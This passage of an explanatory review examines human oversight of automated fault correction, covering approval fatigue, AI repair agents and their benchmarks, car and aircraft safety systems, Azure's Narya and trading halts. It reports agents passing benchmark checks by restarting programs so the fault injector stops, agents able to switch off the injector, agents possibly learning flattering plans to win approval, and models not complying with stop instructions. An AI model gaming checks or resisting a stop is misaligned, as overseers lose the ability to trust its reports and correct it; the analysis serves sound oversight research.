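Supervising AI agents might erode judgment as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other researchers' evidence and reports no new experiment. In their account, an agent produces more material than its user can read in time and repeatedly requests permission to continue. After enough requests, the user approves them without reading closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Meanwhile, the user does less of the underlying work and so gets worse at judging it.

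Developers may also treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the agent on it. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, the agent may learn to write such plans, whether or not they are sound. That would make the next user's job even harder. Mitchell and colleagues rightly present this feedback loop as a possibility, because they infer it from how developers train models and from studies of models that flatter their users.

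The most relevant evidence here comes from experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. They trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that the programmers' abilities had declined. Other evidence comes from different activities, such as an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. That result may be more relevant to essay writing than to oversight. To test directly whether supervising agents weakens people's abilities, researchers could plant errors in agents' work before and after several months of supervision, and compare the supervisors with people who had kept doing the work by hand.

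Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The students who saw their aid fail did learn, after a single failure. But when nobody discovers an agent's mistake, its user will count it as another success and may become less careful.

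The 11 students who opened all the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis are good evidence against relying on better explanations and fuller logs alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures that make people think for themselves, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, planting known errors for reviewers to catch, which Reid and colleagues also suggest, and regular practice without AI. Bainbridge likewise recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift.

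She would have objected to making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The second life-support experiment suggests that a limited loss of trust is acceptable, since the students' trust recovered and they kept checking carefully. Planted errors must be harmless, though, so they suit reviews of proposed repairs better than repairs already under way. Tracking how quickly reviewers work and how much they miss is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Employees who fear for their jobs may learn to look mainly for planted errors.

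### What people want a machine to do

When a fault leaves no time for a person to step in, people can still influence the correction by saying beforehand what they would want. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder and colleagues, 2019) described a self-driving car that could either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, where each action might hit a different road user. People's answers varied with the probabilities of a collision when they knew them, and changed less from case to case when they didn't. When the probabilities were unknown, people tended to treat staying in the lane as the reasonable default. Some preferred staying even when swerving had the lower expected loss. People were also more forgiving after a collision if the car had stayed in its lane.

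An emergency stop in the lane is a kind of halt, so this looks like a preference for halting over a machine-chosen correction. If a car estimates a 30% chance of hitting someone by braking in its lane and a 20% chance by swerving, with equally bad injuries, and its estimates are right, staying in the lane causes an average of ten more collisions per 100 such emergencies. But if the car has underestimated the danger of swerving by more than ten percentage points, staying is the better choice. A car that brakes in its lane is also easier for other road users to predict than one that swerves. As with other halts by default, the case for staying weakens as the machine's estimates improve.

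In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), millions of people visited a website and chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They showed some preference for the car to stay on course, but it was weak compared with their preferences for saving more lives and for saving people over animals. This seems to conflict with Meder's results, perhaps because the scenarios were different. Visitors to the website knew exactly who would die in each case, so doing nothing was hard to defend if it killed more people. Meder's participants often had only a probability, or no information at all. Most real faults involve similar uncertainty, so Meder's study is the better guide to a repair program that can't reliably predict the effects of its repair.

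Neither study could show what people would accept after a real accident, such as one that killed a friend. Website visitors also have as long as they like to think and nothing to lose. Many of the Moral Machine's choices depend on features such as age or social status, which a car may be unable to recognise reliably in the fraction of a second before a crash. If it can't recognise them, it can't apply preferences that depend on them.

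Although people take minutes to form these preferences and the machine acts in milliseconds, it can still follow them if they are turned beforehand into a rule it can apply. Airlines likewise set their speeds for aborting a take-off in advance. A ban on deleting the only copy of a patient's record is such a rule, whereas "do what patients would want" leaves the whole judgment to the software. Designers can also check a rule by showing people what it would have done in past faults, since people often discover what they object to only when they see a particular case.

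People have preferences about who acts, as well as about the outcome. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The drivers in Inagaki and Sheridan's study did not fully accept a car that blocked their steering. Such preferences affect safety, because people may disable a correction they resent. But these preferences are a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that follows its users' preferences may remove the checks that keep them alert.

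Finally, people disagree about what a machine should do. The Moral Machine's answers varied between groups of countries, and the patients of a single clinic could easily be just as divided. Suppose the clinic with the full disk asks 100 patients what its software should do. Fifty-five want it to delete the old logs, and 45 want it to close the booking page and keep the logs. Following the majority would permanently destroy logs that nearly half of the patients want to keep. If the clinic also asks which options patients could accept, it may find that 90 would accept moving the logs elsewhere, which is slower and was nobody's first choice.

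When no such compromise exists, reversibility is a reasonable tie-breaker. The clinic can reopen a booking page tomorrow, but it can't recover the logs, so closing the page gives people time to settle the disagreement. On the road, braking and swerving may both be irreversible, so somebody with the authority has to choose a rule beforehand and publish it. Letting each car's owner choose would be simpler, but pedestrians are also at risk and would have no say.

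## Experiments with software that repairs faults

A rule chosen in advance is useful only if the machine applies it well during a fault. Researchers can test repair software safely by running a copy of an online service, introducing a fault, and recording whether the repair works, fails or makes matters worse.

### A budget for false corrections

Automated repair often relies on *runbooks*, which pair each type of fault with a fixed repair. A language model can suggest repairs for faults that no runbook covers, but its suggestions may be wrong. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, by Chengxiao Dai and colleagues, describes a system that can carry out a suggested repair, escalate to an engineer, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

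The system learns from records of past incidents. Its objective is to

maximise expected repair success, subject to expected false corrections ≤ budget

A repair earns one point if it resolves the incident and loses points if it fails or makes the incident worse. Partial repairs and escalations earn nothing. The system counts false corrections separately, and the operator sets a limit on them. During training, each false correction incurs a penalty, which rises while the system is over the limit and falls while it is under. If the penalty were fixed, enough successful repairs could outweigh any number of false ones.

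A budget of this kind controls only the average, so it can't rule out a single disastrous repair. Dai and colleagues therefore check every suggested repair against three more limits:

- *Reach* is the estimated share of services that the repair would disturb. The system learns this from which services changed within a minute of past repairs.
- *Irreversibility* is one minus the estimated chance of undoing the repair in reasonable time.
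- *Model disagreement* is how much five prediction models, each trained on a different sample of the records, differ about the outcome.

The system rejects any repair that violates one of these limits, however well it does on the other two. Suppose that restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) each have a 70% chance of success. Restarting the database has a reach of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a reach of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. A single risk score that combined these numbers would also distinguish the two repairs, but a system using it might approve the deletion of a clinic's only copy of a file, because the small reach would offset the irreversibility. The side-effect penalties discussed earlier allow a similar trade-off, because a large enough reward can outweigh the disruption.

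In one test case, a network fault affected a payment service. The runbook's repair was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and spread the problem to six other services. The new system rejected the restart because it estimated its irreversibility at 0.59, just above the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. The designers wanted this behaviour, but the restart would have passed if the estimate had been 0.05 lower.

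### How much of the gain came from people

Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a mock booking service made of 41 small programs. They introduced 11 types of fault, such as overloaded processors, lost network traffic and wrong clocks, into one program at a time. This produced 8,320 recorded decisions, of which they kept 15% for the final test. The limit on false corrections was 10%.

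| System | False corrections | Incidents resolved | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbooks | 18.3% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Language model with no gate | 21.4% | 72.4% | 0% |
| New system | 11.2% | 78.6% | 36.5% |

The new system made 39% fewer false corrections than the runbooks, although it went slightly over its budget. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the budget is not a formal guarantee, because it depends on new incidents resembling the old ones.

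The comparison is much less impressive given the escalation rates in the last column. The new system passed more than a third of its cases to people, while the runbooks passed on none. An escalated case can't become a false correction by the software, and it counts as resolved if a person then fixes the fault. A system can therefore improve on both measures just by escalating more cases.

The budget applies to false corrections as a share of all decisions. If the reported rates do too, then by a rough calculation the new system carried out repairs in at most 63.5% of cases, and at least 17.6% of those repairs were false, which is only slightly below the runbooks' 18.3%. Runbooks that handed a random 36.5% of their cases to people would have had a rate of about 11.6%, almost as low as the new system's. The new system's higher success rate may also come from handing cases to people. If people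 resolved 90% of the cases they received, the software resolved only about 72% of the cases it kept, a smaller share than the runbooks resolved.

For a fairer comparison, Dai and colleagues adjusted five systems so that each escalated about 34% of cases to a human. The new system then had a false-correction rate of 11.4% and resolved 78.4% of incidents. The best of the others, which had a budget for false corrections but no separate limits on reach and irreversibility, had a rate of 13.8% and resolved 77.1%. A version of the new system with a fixed escalation threshold had a rate of 14.1% and resolved 76.8%. This is the best evidence for the design, because it suggests that separate limits and a flexible threshold make better use of the same amount of human help. The comparison leaves out the runbooks and the ungated language model, so the improvement over ordinary practice remains uncertain.

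The budget does give operators some control. When Dai and colleagues tightened it to 5%, the system escalated 48.2% of cases and its false corrections fell to 7.8%. When they loosened it to 20%, the system escalated 18.4% of cases and its false corrections were 16.2%. By the same calculation as before, about 15% of its repairs were false with the tight budget and 20% with the loose one, so tightening the budget reduced the error rate among repairs as well as the number of repairs.

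The system also worked fairly well when diagnoses were wrong. When the experimenters replaced 30% of the diagnoses with random ones, false corrections rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. A wrong diagnosis can make a dangerous repair look promising, but it doesn't make the repair easier to undo, so the limits still block it.

It is harder to know how the system would work with real engineers, because the training records came from a simulated operator, which usually picked suitable repairs but chose at random a quarter of the time. A real engineer may be tired, or may accept the software's diagnosis without taking in the evidence, as many of the students in the life-support experiment did. The system also escalated fewer cases when engineers were busier, from 27.8% at half load to 2.8% at 80% load. This keeps the queue short, but engineers are busiest during a major outage, when false corrections may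 do the most harm.

Two features of the test probably made repair look easier than it is. The test counted an incident as resolved if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, even if the repair caused trouble an hour later. The system also chose from only 12 repairs, all with known properties. Dai and colleagues explain that it would need different methods to handle repairs with adjustable settings, such as how many servers to add. The results therefore provide little evidence about software that writes its own repairs.

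### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Software can try a repair and reverse it if the system gets worse, instead of predicting which repairs are safe. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents built to work this way. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts repairs and a fourth undoes them.

In each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and runs up to 20 commands. It then compares the severity of the fault before and after, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If severity has risen, it restores the recorded state. It can then try a different plan, up to nine times.

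For example, one repair installs a faulty version of a program, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, and severity returns to 15. Another repair moves work off a machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. STRATUS keeps this repair because it compares severity only at the start and end of the attempt. This comparison is sensible because many good repairs temporarily take something out of service.

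Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity after a completed repair attempt is never higher than it was when the fault was detected. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that attempts have a maximum length, and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, so it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Its designers acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard when a repair affects an application's own data or anything outside the system.

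The guarantee also does not cover harm done before severity falls back from 30 to 15, such as customers being turned away. Severity includes only what its designers chose to count, so STRATUS would keep a repair that exposed patients' records without setting off an alert.

The experiments used AIOpsLab, a set of test problems that Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *AIOpsLab*, created for AI agents that manage cloud services. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems, and the best rival using the same model solved 6. The more informative comparison is with weaker versions of STRATUS itself:

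| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries after undoing | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the pattern is clear. Retrying helped little unless the software first cleaned up the damage from its failed repair. A plausible explanation is that this damage leaves the next attempt starting from a worse position.

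The successful version took more than 13 minutes on average. At that speed, the online shop with the double charges would again do better to close its checkout before the software starts experimenting. Undo-and-retry suits faults that do little harm while they last, or systems that already have a safe state to wait in.

### Newer scores on cloud faults

AI models have improved much since GPT-4o, but the published scores are hard to compare. The best repair score in the official AIOpsLab table, Microsoft's *Leaderboard*, is 66.7%, but the table lists only older models such as GPT-4. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, report 66.3% for their system on all 86 tasks in their version of AIOpsLab, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An operator can't try five repairs on a live service and keep the best one unless the software can undo the other four. When the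 researchers allowed only one attempt at each of 63 of the tasks, a small model they had trained scored 42.9% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%.

The other well-known benchmark is IBM's *ITBench*. When it first appeared, agents using the best available models resolved only 11.4% of its scenarios for keeping services running. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a later version in May 2026, with 59 tasks that test only diagnosis. The model gets a saved snapshot of an incident and must name the components that caused it. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads the current table, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

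A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of the true causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its suspects that are true causes, so a model that names the only true cause and one other component scores 0.5. IBM and UC Berkeley used a more lenient measure on the original benchmark, the share of true causes that appear in a short list of suspects, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 75.5% on it. The appropriate measure depends on whether an engineer or software acts on the answer. An engineer can review five suspects and dismiss four, but software that repairs every suspect could make four false corrections.

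*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent results on repairs. Its 90 problems include 34 taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS, now running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83.3% of those older problems and 59.0% of 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as damaged disks and self-sustaining overloads. The second rate fell to 30.8% when the experimenters added minor disturbances unrelated to the fault, as a real service would have.

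Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the same model, repaired about three-quarters of the new failures with or without the disturbances. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) cautions that a result on AIOpsLab is specific to a particular combination of agent, interface and scenario. A company can't assume a model's score will carry over to its own repair system.

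Clark and colleagues found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some came across evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing. In the damaged-disk problem, the agents whose runs were examined blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested testing the disk.

About three in ten of the successful repairs by STRATUS on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without added disturbances, followed a wrong diagnosis. It fixed the fault in 78.5% of runs but got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 54.8%. In some cases the agent had matched a familiar symptom to a repair that happened to work. In others it detected that the fault remained and tried again with a new explanation.

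Chen, Pan and colleagues argue that restoring a service doesn't require knowing why it failed, because software can move work off a faulty machine before anyone has found the broken part. They are right as far as customers are concerned, but an engineer who sees a confident diagnosis followed by a successful repair will tend to believe the diagnosis even if it is wrong, and may leave the real cause in place.

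### Passing the check without repairing the fault

A repair counts as successful in a benchmark if it passes the benchmark's check, which may not require fixing the fault. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair problems (50%) in ITBench, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent on the same model. But Chen, Pan and colleagues disclose that it solved eight of these nine by restarting the failing programs one after another. The tool that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted programs, so it stopped injecting faults into them and the symptoms went away. Restarting would not have fixed a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

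Clark and colleagues add that a simple loop that keeps restarting programs could "solve" 8 of the 18 problems by clearing the alert. They also note that in both AIOpsLab and ITBench the agent can see the fault injector and could switch it off. This resembles the plant software that raised its own alarm limit, but here the flaw was in the researchers' test.

The restarts show that a high score can come from a weak check. If developers train agents on such a check, they will reward restarts that merely postpone the failure. The restarts do not show that the agents were trying to cheat, because restarting is a standard repair and sometimes the right one.

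Clark and colleagues' own benchmark hides the fault injector from the agents. It checks for the fault itself and for signs that the service works again, such as successful customer requests, rather than relying on alerts. This is a clear improvement, but it depends on the experimenters knowing which fault they introduced. The operator of a real service doesn't know the fault and can only check that the symptoms have gone. STRATUS combines three such checks: the alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed, and the components are running normally. A restart that hides a slow memory leak would pass all three until the memory filled up again.

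Monitoring the system after the repair is a partial remedy. Suppose a leak brings a server down every six hours and a restart takes a minute. A check ten minutes after each restart would record a success every time, but a record of repeated restarts would show by the next day that something was wrong. The software could be required to escalate after the third restart of the same server. This rule is easy to enforce and doesn't require the software to understand the fault.

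### Asking when the instruction is unclear

Cloud repair benchmarks provide little evidence about whether an agent would ask a person for help. The standard tools in SREGym let an agent read measurements and logs, trace requests, run commands and submit its answers, but not ask anyone a question. An agent that doesn't know whether it may delete a file has to guess or leave the file alone. Since the score depends on fixing the fault, guessing is often the better strategy.

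Dai and colleagues' system can request human input, but mostly because of doubt about whether a repair will work, which it measures by the disagreement among its prediction models. This measure doesn't reflect doubt about what people want. On the clinic's full disk, all five models might predict that deleting the old logs would free enough space. Disagreement would then be close to zero, even though the patients are divided about whether to keep the logs. The limit on irreversibility might still block the deletion, but it would also block the deletion of worthless temporary files.

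To test for the second kind of doubt, researchers could give agents the same fault with two versions of the instructions. One version would tell the agent to free disk space and keep the access logs, and the other would not mention the logs. A good agent would proceed in the first case and ask in the second. The test would have to count needless questions as well as harmful guesses, or an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score. It should also include faults that get worse while the agent waits for an answer.

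An agent may ask a person for a decision and then not follow it. In tests, some AI models have not complied with an instruction to stop, so several designs place the controls outside the model. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), the agents can express repairs only as combinations of seven basic actions. A separate program checks each plan before it runs and returns a reason if it rejects one. The agent has up to three attempts to produce an acceptable plan. Yang and colleagues instead divide the work between an agent that investigates faults and can only read, and an agent that makes changes and can use only approved commands.

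The protection depends on which actions are on the list. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that two sets of actions can look equally capable and still differ greatly in their reach and in how easily people can undo them. A single typed command may do the work of many mouse clicks, which makes it quicker to log and review but also makes each mistake larger. An approved action can also be the wrong one. If "restart a server" is on the list, the agent can restart a healthy server in the middle of a payment, unless the list also limits which servers it may restart and when.

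## Measurements from systems in use

Some automatic correction systems that are permitted only a few actions have run for years in cars, aircraft and data centres. Their records show how often a correction helps, if someone can work out what would have happened without it.

### Brakes that act alone

An automatic emergency brake's only action is to brake when the car is about to hit something. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states for its *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025). Vehicles with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside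 a vehicle, it was only 9%.

Owners of newer cars may drive more, or more carefully, so simply comparing crash counts would be misleading. The analysts therefore used *quasi-induced exposure*, which compares crashes the system should prevent with crashes it should not affect. Suppose 200 cars without the system hit the car ahead and 200 are struck from behind, while 100 cars with the system hit the car ahead and 200 are struck from behind. Being struck from behind depends mostly on the other driver, so the equal counts of 200 make it seem that the two groups met similar traffic, and the system seems to have halved the crashes into the car ahead.

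False activations could distort this calculation, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be struck from behind. If needless braking raised the last number from 200 to 220, the estimated benefit would rise from 50% to about 55%, because the extra collisions would be counted as extra driving. MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that analyses the partnership's data, tested the method against recorded mileage by comparing how often cars with and without emergency braking were struck from behind. It reports that the test validated the method, so needless braking probably doesn't cause enough collisions to change the 49% by much.

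Needless braking can also frighten people without causing a crash. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking without cause, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. This is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience a false activation never write to a regulator, so the true rate could be many times higher, and police reports can't be used to measure it either.

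The crash data also bear on Inagaki and Sheridan's conclusion that acting prevents more accidents than warning. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) examined crashes in which a car left the road and no other vehicle was involved. A lane-departure warning alone made no significant difference, while a warning combined with automatic steering reduced these crashes by about 5%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by about 9%. Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a collision warning, so the 49% is the effect of both systems together. In a 2017 study of earlier car models, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety measured the effect of a warning with and without automatic braking. She found 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes with a warning alone and 50% fewer with both.

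Carmakers supplied the partnership's data and helped to direct the analysis, so it is reassuring that the partnership's findings agree with those of an insurer-funded body. The partnership's follow-up also found a larger reduction, 55%, in front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Neither of its studies records whether the system was switched on at the time of the crash. The figures therefore measure the effect of fitting a car with the system, and if some owners had turned it off, the effect of a system that is switched on would be larger.

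### Flying the recovery and returning control

The US Air Force has used an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Its designers at the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can also override the system.

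In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. An automatic recovery system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness and kept flying. He could not have approved or supervised the system's response while unconscious.

By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Without the usual comparison group, investigators work out from the recorded flight path whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. The answer is hardly in doubt when an unconscious pilot was in a dive, but it is less certain when a conscious pilot might have pulled up half a second later. The organisations doing the counting also built or bought the system. A count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries and any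 tendency of pilots to fly lower because they trust the system.

### Choosing repairs by live experiment

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. When a server fails, all the customers on it are interrupted. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a program Microsoft put into service in June 2019 that predicts such failures and acts before they happen.

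Narya can keep new customers off a suspect server, move running virtual machines to a healthy server, reload the suspect server's operating system, send it to technicians, or do nothing. Engineers combine these actions into a few preset sequences. They considered letting the software explore combinations freely, but judged the possible harm to customers too great.

Before Narya, Microsoft gave every suspect server the same treatment. It blocked new customers, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, forced off any who were left and sent the server for repair. Microsoft couldn't tell whether another response would have worked better, because it never saw the results of one. Narya randomly assigns servers with the same warning sign to different sequences of actions, then counts customers' interruptions over the following 10 to 30 days, including any on the servers that customers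 were moved to. In some experiments, the share of servers assigned to each sequence stays fixed until one sequence is clearly better. In others, Narya gradually assigns more servers to whichever sequence is doing best while still trying the rest.

In March 2020 this produced an estimated 26% fewer interruptions from the targeted hardware faults than the old policy would have. Always choosing the best available sequence would have reduced them by 35%. Microsoft measured its own product, but the comparison is a good one because, with random assignment, the groups of servers should differ only by chance.

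After a few successful offline tests, the engineers expected that reloading the operating system would help servers with a certain disk-controller error. Narya tried it on 51 servers, and it failed on every one because the servers did not pass the preliminary checks. For over two months, doing nothing about another fault looked slightly better than moving the customers, but then moving them became consistently better. Levy and colleagues don't know what had changed. A fixed rule based on the first two months would have gone out of date without anyone noticing.

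About one in five of the servers that Narya marked was a false alarm, and it missed about half of the failures it was meant to predict. A false alarm does little harm if the virtual machines on the server are moved successfully, because they pause only briefly. The learned part of the predictor gives a median warning of 2.4 days, and servers with a longer warning had more virtual machines moved successfully before the server failed.

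Narya's target counts interruptions rather than hours of lost service, partly because customers had told Microsoft that frequent interruptions annoyed them more than a single longer one. By this measure, one ten-hour outage is better than two one-minute outages, though some customers would disagree. Random assignment means that some customers get the worse response so that later ones can get the better one. Microsoft limits this harm by capping how often Narya may use each action and requiring a minimum number of observations before it acts on what it has learned. When Levy and colleagues simulated the disk-controller experiment without such safeguards, the software settled on one action too early in 27% of runs, and in about a fifth of those runs that action was the worst one.

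Comparing a new policy with an old one can also overstate the new one's benefit. In July 2020 the measured savings jumped because a firmware update made one warning sign appear on many healthy servers. The old policy would have handled these false alarms badly, so Narya looked better without having improved. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure, reasonably assuming that engineers would have fixed the old policy if they had still been using it.

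Narya's successor went into use in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues write in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it has cut reboots by a further 36% or more, but this is a company's statement about its own service, and they describe no comparison group. The successor does escalate some cases. If it can't move a customer's machine, it sends the customer a request to do so by a deadline, which may be up to a week away.

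### Halting a whole market

A market-wide trading halt stops everyone at once, so it leaves no untreated group for comparison, whereas Microsoft can treat one server and leave another alone. US exchanges suspend share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies. The pause is meant to give investors time to learn what is happening and decide what to do.

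As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7%, the limit that triggers a trading halt, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. It never reached the next limit of 13%, although it closed 12% down on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those four days without it. The fall on the 16th shows at least that a pause doesn't end a decline that investors think is justified.

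Trading halts went much worse in China. From the start of 2016, its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and closed for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, trading paused, and within about ten minutes of reopening the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit both limits so quickly that the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

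Critics blamed a *magnet effect*, in which an approaching halt speeds up the selling that triggers it. Suppose the index is down 4.5% and an investor needs to sell some shares by tomorrow. She could spread her sales over the afternoon, but a halt at 5% may take away her chance, so she sells now. This pushes the index closer to 5% and gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a mathematical model to show that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile, which makes the halt more likely.

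The speed of the second fall on both days in China fits this account. After the first pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The halt may have sped up the selling, but it can't have been the only cause. Investors had other reasons to sell, since a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and on 7 January the central bank had set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan. The index had also fallen by more than 8% on 24 August 2015, when no market-wide halt existed, and it fell by about 5% on 11 January 2016, after the regulator withdrew the rule.

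Studies of price limits on individual shares have had mixed results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange sped up as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one, which is hard to explain by panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction, after which trading resumes. Plausibly, investors hurry when a halt could keep them from trading for a long time. This would also help explain why the US halts went better than the Chinese ones, since after the first pause the next US limit was six percentage points away and would stop trading for only another 15 minutes. A five-second pause, like the one in US stock-index futures in May 2010, would give investors little reason to hurry.

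None of these studies measures the loss to people who needed to sell while the market was closed. A closed market is safe for an investor who can wait, but not for one who must raise cash the same day.

### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Trading halts leave a public record, but the companies that sell AI agents hold the best data on how people oversee them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

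New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to supervising the agent.

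The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish that the supervision works. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so those with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Users may also interrupt for reasons other than an error. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns, but it isn't known in what share of turns they should have done so.

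Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is encouraging because a good agent should ask more when it is less certain. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The counts also leave out questions it should have asked but didn't.

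The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user often has little to watch before the agent stops. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A supervisor's attention is most likely to fail during these long turns.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people were less involved where the work was harder to check. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible, though some actions in the sample may have been tests with no real consequences. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits.

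Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how attentive they are. If 93% of requests are harmless, a careful user and an inattentive one who refuses 7% at random will both approve 93%. The programmer Simon Willison thinks automatic screening of actions is better than constant requests because of approval fatigue. Testing this view in use would require recording which requests users wrongly approved.

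In computer security, some companies have already removed the human approval step. At a conference in March 2026, PayPal's head of security said the company had done so in "some high-confidence use cases" to respond to attacks at machine speed, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). He gave no error rates. An executive at the software company Snyk suggested logging an AI system's decisions, asking people whether they would have decided the same, and removing the approval step once agreement is close to 100%. The test is useful and takes little effort, but it can't reveal mistakes that people and the system both make.

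### Reviewing twice as much work

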